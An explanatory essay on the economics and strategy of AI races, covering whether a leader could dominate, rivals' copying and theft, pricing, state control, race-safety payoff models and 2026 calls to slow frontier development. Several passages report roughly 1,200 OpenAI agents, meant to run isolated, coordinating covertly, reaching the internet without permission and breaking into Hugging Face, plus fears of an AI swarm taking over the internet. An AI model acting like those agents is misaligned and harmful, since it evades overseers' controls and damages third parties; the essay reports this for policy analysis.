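In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could dominate without force, by growing until it produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily.

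He applies the arithmetic of leads to whole economies. If output can be used to create more AI workers, larger economies could grow faster than smaller ones. Suppose one bloc produces 60 per cent of world output and grows at 3 per cent a year, while the rest of the world produces 40 per cent and grows at 2 per cent. If each growth rate rises in proportion to that economy's output, the larger bloc will produce 86 per cent of the world total when it has grown tenfold and 98 per cent when it has grown a hundredfold.

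Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other three-quarters would form the larger bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output. He notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and thinks a similar change could take America to about 70 per cent. That figure makes sense if the eightfold increase applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

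No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leading country could accept that loss if its economy was about to start doubling every year, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers copy the leader. America might have the best AI, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, so American companies would earn the most by selling AI labour abroad. In his example, AI systems guide German workers in using German factories to build advanced robots, which could then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales, and they might lose the customers to China. Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the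 world only with a large, coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

A company would find it harder still. In Davidson's example, a company gets a monopoly on frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital. It then has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Its factories and robots would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson expected one doubling a year just after human-level AI, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion. He later added that a company emerging from a software intelligence explosion would have much better AI than he had assumed, which makes the faster pace more plausible. He still thinks the company would be unlikely to overtake everyone else, partly because the government would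 have strong military reasons to step in.

### What rivals can copy

A rival can learn from the leader's model without access to its internals, by training its own model on the answers the leader sells. Announcements also help rivals. Davidson recalls that OpenAI's first presentation of o1 included a graph of performance against computing power, which made similar systems much easier to build.

A developer can stop rivals from copying a model's answers by keeping the model inside the company. If it uses each model internally for six months before selling it, rivals that copy every product on the day of release are still six months behind. They may not know how far behind they are, since outside tests cover only what the company sells. Withholding technical details, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's report, has a similar effect.

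Staff can take knowledge to a competitor, sell it or publish it. They might have less to leak if AI systems did the research. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argues that leaks would fall sharply because no people would know the important secrets, and that it would be easy to stop AI systems from leaking them. Events in July 2026 make the last claim doubtful. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that can do this could also leak secrets, whether or not a spy instructed them to.

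Theft could be the fastest way to catch up with the leader. If a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the instructions for training it and perhaps the model itself. A thief who had the model could use it at once, without the months of training needed by one who had only the instructions.

Stealing software doesn't give a rival the leader's chips. In the simple model with r = 2, suppose a rival steals all the leader's software on the first day but has half as many chips. It can run only half as many AI researchers, so its progress takes twice as long. When the leader is three months from its limit, the rival is 15 times behind. A rival with equal chips that stole nothing and started three months late would be only four times behind.

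A lasting lead is more likely to come from chips than from better software. A rival can erase a software lead overnight by stealing the software, and can try more than once. Chips take longer to acquire, and the leader may be able to outbid others for them, because better software makes each chip more valuable to its owner. Davidson suggests that a developer could turn a short lead into a long one by buying most of the world's AI computing power, and also mentions lobbying for favourable regulation and sabotaging rivals. However, the leader can buy chips only as fast as other companies make them and agree to sell them. Google, for example, designs its own chips and would have little reason to sell them to a company about to overtake it.

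### How a lead turns into a price

The price the leader can charge depends on its customers' next-best option. Suppose the leader's AI does an hour of a lawyer's work with $1 worth of chips, and the lawyer costs $50. A rival with less efficient software needs more chips for the same work. If the two companies are otherwise equal and both have plenty of chips, the rival's cost sets the highest price the leader can charge.

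| Leader's advantage in efficiency | Rival's cost per hour | Leader's highest profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | $1.41 | $0.41 |
| 4 | $4 | $3 |
| 16 | $16 | $15 |
| 100 | $100 | $49 |

In the last row, the lawyer is cheaper than the rival's AI, so the lawyer's wage sets the limit. In the first row, the leader could win every customer and still lose money, like the slightly better model in the earlier price war.

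### A single seller

If one developer stayed 16 times ahead and sold its best model, it could charge almost $16 an hour, which is much less than customers paid the lawyer but almost 16 times what the work cost. It might also charge different customers different prices, if it could stop them from reselling. In Davidson's example of German factories, a single AI company could take most of the gains from modernising them, whereas the factories' owners might keep most of the gains if several AI companies competed.

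Investors would have little reason to fund a rival that could not recover its training costs. The leader would have plenty of money for chips and research, and less need to pass savings on to customers, though open-weight models would still limit its prices.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* argues that such a monopoly could follow from the technology itself. The tipping point in its model depends on how quickly data from use improves AI compared with how quickly old data loses its value. The paper predicts that training on human feedback and on AI-generated data will push the industry past that point, and it proposes a data tax or compulsory data sharing. The argument is stronger for human feedback, which comes partly from customers, than for AI-generated data, which a rival with enough chips can produce without any customers.

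Competition law would be of limited use. In the United States, a company that wins a monopoly with a better product may keep it and charge what it likes. It breaks the law if it gains or protects the monopoly by unfairly shutting out rivals, for instance through exclusive contracts. European law also prohibits dominant companies from charging unfair prices, but such cases are rare. Authorities could prevent damage to competition by blocking the leader from buying its competitors.

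Other remedies, such as antitrust suits, may come too late. The US government sued Google over its monopoly in internet search in October 2020. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the suit began. The r = 2 curve in the table goes from its start to its limit in less than half that time.

### A developer that keeps its best model

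A leader might instead sell only older models and use the newest one to run its own businesses. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* calls part of this the "Cannibalization Effect", in which model developers displace the firms that build products on their models.

Opening a law firm would not by itself free the leader from competition, because law firms using the rival's AI could still do the work for about $16 an hour plus their other costs. Keeping the model in-house could pay anyway, since finished legal work gives rivals less to copy than unlimited access to the model's answers. The developer could also organise a new firm around the model at once, while existing firms took years to adapt, and it could use the chips for its own research when it wasn't serving clients.

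A developer that kept its AI to itself could lose a lot of sales. Grace points out that whoever invented writing should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of taking power, even though writing must have looked like a good way to speed up further invention. Christiano argues more generally that a technology is more useful the more widely its owner can deploy it. A single developer would be slow to enter every industry, especially those that need factories, licences or patients' trust. It would probably begin with software, finance and advertising, where it could do most of the work on computers.

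Prices for older models would fall towards what rivals charged, unless the leader moved so many chips to its own projects that it created a shortage. The newest model would have no price, so outsiders would struggle to tell how far ahead the leader was. The leader's customers would have a reason to invest less, because it might start competing with them if their products succeeded. Rivals could win some of those customers by promising to stay out of their industries.

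American law seldom forces a company to deal with its competitors. But in 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a ski company that had ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival, so withdrawing a model from customers would be legally riskier than never selling it. European authorities can order a dominant company to supply competitors with something they cannot do without if a refusal would eliminate competition. In 2004 the European Commission used this power to make Microsoft disclose technical information that rival software needed to work with Windows. Forcing a developer to share its best model would be more drastic and would also spread any dangers the model posed.

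### Equal developers and scarce chips

Copying might keep several developers close in capability. None could then charge much more than its running costs, but AI could still be expensive if those costs were high.

Suppose three developers can each do the lawyer's hour with the same number of chips, and the rent for those chips is $1. There are too few chips for all the work customers want, so customers bid the price of an hour up to $10. Each developer would pay $2 in rent to earn another $10, so they bid against each other until the rent is nearly $10. Customers pay the same as they would if the developers kept the profit, but the money goes to whoever owns or makes the chips.

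High rents would draw investment into chip factories, power stations and data centres. As supply grew, rents would fall and customers would get most of the benefit. Developers would find it harder to pay for new models, since each model would earn little before competitors copied it. Some developers might merge, accept money from chip suppliers or depend on owners with other sources of profit. A developer with its own chips could keep the income that its competitors spent on rent.

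Competition authorities could do more here, because there would still be rivals to protect. They could block mergers among the last few developers and challenge contracts that reserved scarce chips for a favoured customer. They could also watch for agreements on price, though American law would normally allow three companies to match each other's prices without an agreement. Authorities could do little to relieve a real shortage, because stopping unfair contracts doesn't increase the supply of chips.

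Faster self-improvement could disrupt this arrangement. At r = 2, among companies that start with the same software, those with more chips would pull ahead, and every company would have a growing reason to stop selling anything a rival could copy.

### Control by the state

Governments might intervene in this competition. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A government that believed this would be unlikely to treat the leading AI developer as an ordinary software company. Bostrom thought that powerful states might monitor or take over leading projects, but noted that they might struggle to detect a small one that had been secret from the start. Today's developers are easier to detect because they use enormous data centres.

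A milder option is to regulate the leader like an electricity company. In the earlier hypothetical example, a sole seller spent $2 per million tokens on training and $1 on running the model. A regulator that allowed a 10 per cent profit on the training cost would set the price at $3.20. Everyone could buy on the same terms, and rivals might get guaranteed access to the model for their own products.

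Setting prices to cover costs plus a fixed return on investment suits an industry whose costs change slowly. If running costs fell by three-quarters a year, a price the regulator fixed annually would soon be far too high. The fixed return also gives the company a reason to buy more equipment than it needs. And a company certain of its profit might feel little pressure to improve, though some people would welcome slower progress.

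Full state control would replace the market with political decisions. The government could offer AI to its citizens below cost, reserve the best systems for the army or refuse to sell abroad. Taxes could pay for research that private investors considered too risky. Domestic rivals might have to join the national project. Foreign customers would look for another supplier, as Davidson expects German manufacturers to do if America stopped selling to them.

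Competition law does little to constrain a government's own decisions. Protection would have to come from courts, legislatures and divided control over the AI, which Chan and colleagues fear the AI could weaken. Officials with secret access to a frontier system could use it to influence important decision-makers, and a government that automated its work would need fewer people's cooperation. Davidson's related point about outgrowing the world is that a small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI could block trade and copying much more effectively than a democracy whose companies wanted to export.

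## How do rivals behave when they believe the first takes all?

Companies and governments have to act before anyone knows whether a lead in AI can last, so they act on what they expect the winner to get. If they expect the winner to get everything, they have reason to spend more and take bigger risks, even if the gains later turn out to be shared.

### Paying to be first

Economists have partly answered this question by studying patent races. The first firm to make an invention gets the patent, and a rival that finishes a week later may get nothing. In the simplest models, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the firms' total research spending.

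Suppose two identical firms compete for a patent worth 100. Each will spend 25, because at that level, spending one more unit raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about 1. Together they spend half the patent's value, although each would have had the same chance if both had spent 1. If the winner instead gets 60 and the runner-up 40, only 20 depends on winning, and each firm spends 5.

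*Racing to Ruin* (2026) cites work from the 1980s by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers, who found that rivals in uncertain research try hardest when neither is far ahead. A belief that the winner takes all should therefore strongly affect frontier developers, who are only a few months apart.

### Rushing

A firm can also get ahead by skipping safety work. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each can either be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. A firm that rushes against a careful rival finishes first 80 per cent of the time. But each firm that rushes adds an independent 20 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize.

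If the winner takes everything, a lone rusher has an expected payoff of 64, which is the prize of 100 times the 0.8 chance of avoiding disaster times the 0.8 chance of winning. Its careful rival has an expected payoff of 16. If both rush, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 0.64, and each has an expected payoff of 32. The table compares these payoffs with those from two ways of dividing the prize more equally.

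| Winner's share | Both careful | Lone rusher | Its careful rival | Both rush | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 each | 64 | 16 | 32 each | Both rush |
| 70 | 50 each | 49.6 | 30.4 | 32 each | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 60 | 50 each | 44.8 | 35.2 | 32 each | Both stay careful |

When the winner takes all, a firm does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 64 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 32 instead of 16 if the rival rushes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms rush and get 32 when both would get 50 by being careful. If the winner and loser split the prize 60 to 40, a firm does better by being careful whatever its rival does. At 70 to 30, it does slightly better by doing the same as its rival, so its choice depends on whether it trusts the rival to be careful.

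Firms make these decisions based on how they believe the prize will be divided, even if they are wrong. If the market would actually split 60 to 40 but both firms believe the winner takes all, both will rush, and each will get 32 on average instead of 50.

Believing that the race happens only once adds to the pressure to rush. If the firms in the top row expected to compete again, each could promise to stay careful for as long as the other did. Rushing would gain a firm 14 now but lose it 18 in every later round, so the promise would hold if the chance of another round was always at least 44 per cent. Someone who thinks a singularity will settle the contest for good expects no later rounds. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careful developers spend more and move more slowly, and it distinguishes races that end soon from races that end in the distant future.

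*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a risk that could grow to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe choices, and a taste for risk alone could not explain them. The experiment did not vary the competitive structure, so it can't show how people would react if the winner took a larger share. Players' unsafe choices also put only themselves at risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm careful developers too.

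### Racing to the precipice

In the two-firm example, a firm can only rush or be careful. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is small, capability matters little, and even a very capable team can lose to one that skips precautions.

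Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, but if e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as a believer in winner-take-all would.

The mechanism is easiest to follow when all teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and doing so is worth about s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity, so the second team holds back only if s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and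 the chance falls to 40 per cent.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 2. Each entry is the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
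| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams raises the danger, and so, usually, does a larger number of teams. Knowing where the teams stand also raises it, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team without that knowledge can only weigh the average gain from cutting precautions against the average risk.

There are two exceptions. First, extra teams make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. Second, teams may be safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own when both μ and enmity are low. For two teams with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance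 of disaster is 42 per cent if they know everyone's capability and 56 per cent if each knows only its own.

The percentages mean little in themselves, because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. Given the result about knowledge, publishing how close developers are to each other could make the leader take more risks, but without that information rivals can't check a promise to slow down. EA Forum's *ai race* adds that a culture of secrecy could prevent rivals from trusting each other, and that leaders who describe AI as winner-take-all may make cooperation harder.

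### States: trust or sabotage?

For a government, a disaster may be much worse than losing the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also imply a race would be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation is possible.

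The payoff example shows when they would be right. Suppose the winner still takes all, but each side also loses 80 in a disaster. A side that rushes alone can then expect 48, less than the 50 that each side gets if both are careful. But if its rival rushes, a side can expect 3.2 from rushing and 0 from being careful. Each side will therefore be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful too. If the loss is less than 70, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is more than 100, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

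This depends on both governments taking the danger seriously. If they thought each rusher added only a 2 per cent chance of disaster, a lone rusher would expect a payoff of about 77, and both would race again. A treaty might then require convincing officials of the risk before negotiating over trust.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it can't treat their behaviour as fixed. They also think advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

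Amodei disagrees that stopping would serve democracies, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A deal between two governments might also fail because developers elsewhere kept going. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious project could decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 41 per cent.

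In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that seems about to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack. States would hold back out of fear rather than trust, which they compare to nuclear deterrence in the Cold War. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

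In theory, even a fairly small threat of sabotage could deter rushing. In the original winner-take-all example, a lone rusher expects 64 and a careful player 50, so a 22 per cent chance that sabotage would ruin the rusher's project is enough. But rivals must leave careful projects alone, because if they attacked both kinds equally often, rushing would still have the higher expected payoff.

Telling the two apart would be hard, because a software-driven intelligence explosion could happen in existing data centres, inside a company that kept its best model to itself. A government would also have to act quickly. On the continuous r = 2 curve, efficiency rises more than tenfold between months 12 and 18, so a state that took six months to agree on an attack might strike too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see limits to this kind of deterrence and a risk of escalation, since the target might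 retaliate.

### The companies ask for a brake

In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blogger blamed the rush on market competition and on the two leading companies' need to pay off their debts. Debt can make a company hurry even if it expects to share the market.

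On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also worried him, because he thought a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

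1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and Musk replied, "Dario is right."

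President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Hopkins (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*, quotes him as blaming "very negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". Trump also argued that slowing down would help China. Huang dismisses talk of a singularity. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to many of the competitors, so it profits from a race whoever wins.

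On 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. The United States and China had also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

The calls had produced no new laws and no real enforcement by the end of November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. On 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and power for a government agency to block models whose capabilities outrun their safety.

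Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. This would set a legal minimum for part of the generation time in Ord's model. In the earlier example, where each generation takes a month and doubles software efficiency, a 60-day wait would cut a year's growth from about 4,000-fold to about 16-fold, and a 90-day wait to about eightfold. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

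The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and Hassabis backed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

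### Which acts fit a winner-take-all race?

Calls for binding limits are consistent with a winner-take-all race. In the top row of the payoff table, both firms would welcome a law that stopped them both, since each would get 50 instead of 32, but each would still rush until the law took effect. A firm in that position would have reason to say, as Amodei does, that only a law can make every company comply.

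Slowing down alone is much harder to reconcile with a belief that the first takes all. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has paused the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

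Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect of a six-week stop depends on the growth curve. If software efficiency doubles every six months, stopping for six weeks leaves a company's software less efficient by a factor of 1.2 than it would have been. On the r = 2 curve, three months before the leader's limit, the factor is 2.25. A company that thought it was on that curve and expected the first to take everything would be very reluctant to stop. Anthropic must expect the race to end later, expect to share the gains, or consider the danger worse than falling behind.

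The sacrifice is also smaller than six weeks of lost work, because smaller-scale research continues and better security protects the next model from theft by rivals. Anthropic itself waits only 14 days before a new model may help build the next, but it wants the law to require 60 to 90. In the example with one-month generations, a 14-day wait would still allow about 300-fold growth in a year.

Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The shares should have fallen if investors believed that the first company would take all and that six weeks could decide the winner. But investors may also have welcomed rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors, so the rise is only weak evidence that they rejected either belief.

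Anthropic's fundraising looks more like a race. The company raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, the largest such sale ever. The Week's *Anthropic* reports a New York Times writer's view that it will spend the money on computing power to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. But a company with fast-growing sales and too few chips would buy more of them even in a market with many lasting sellers. The same is true of the cloud companies and their data centres. Their spending would be evidence of a belief in winner-take-all only if it were too high for a share of the market to repay, and the companies' published totals don't show that it is.

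A company may withhold a model out of caution or to gain an advantage over rivals. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly think their strongest internal models are too dangerous to release. But a company racing to be first would also keep its best model for its own research, so outsiders would need to know how the company uses the model internally to tell the two motives apart.

The call to slow down might serve whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it came from Anthropic, the company that was winning. If every developer slowed equally, Anthropic would stay in front. That doesn't explain why Altman and Musk agreed so quickly, although agreeing commits them to little when no law is close to passing.

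Amodei says his company is driven instead by what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. He admits that this works best for a leader and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore makes others race towards superintelligence too, when it could set an example from second place. He also finds that the companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

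Together, these acts look most like the middle row of the payoff table. The companies take some costly precautions but keep them small enough to stay in the race, and they ask for assurance that others will do the same.

### Does antitrust law stop rivals from slowing down together?

Companies that trusted each other might still break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn competitors' agreements to restrict output without weighing their benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a pacing agreement could count as restricting output or slowing innovation, and that a statute on joint research gives only partial protection.

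By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately, so the consumers have to show an agreement. Anthropic chose its delay alone, so the delay does not need a waiver.

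*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, because the two together could keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, formerly the government's chief antitrust lawyer, said that genuine cooperation on safety needed no exemption.

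Kanter and the companies may both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Two developers could probably warn each other about a way of stealing models, but agreeing not to train new ones before January would be much riskier.

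An earlier proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, falls between these cases. It suggests that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its research, and other developers should then pause related work until suitable precautions are in place. The first pause is one company's decision, but the others are harder to defend if they follow from an agreement. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether such slowdowns need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

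A law would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other. It would also bind a company that preferred to rush. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules while start-ups can't. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies. That would protect most start-ups, but not those trying to reach the frontier.

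Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that Sacks has also argued that compulsory approval of new models would let China win. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, and each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations of models. The lead would shrink less if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, because the waits would then delay Chinese developers too. Amodei wants to combine the waiting period with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres, to slow Chinese developers.
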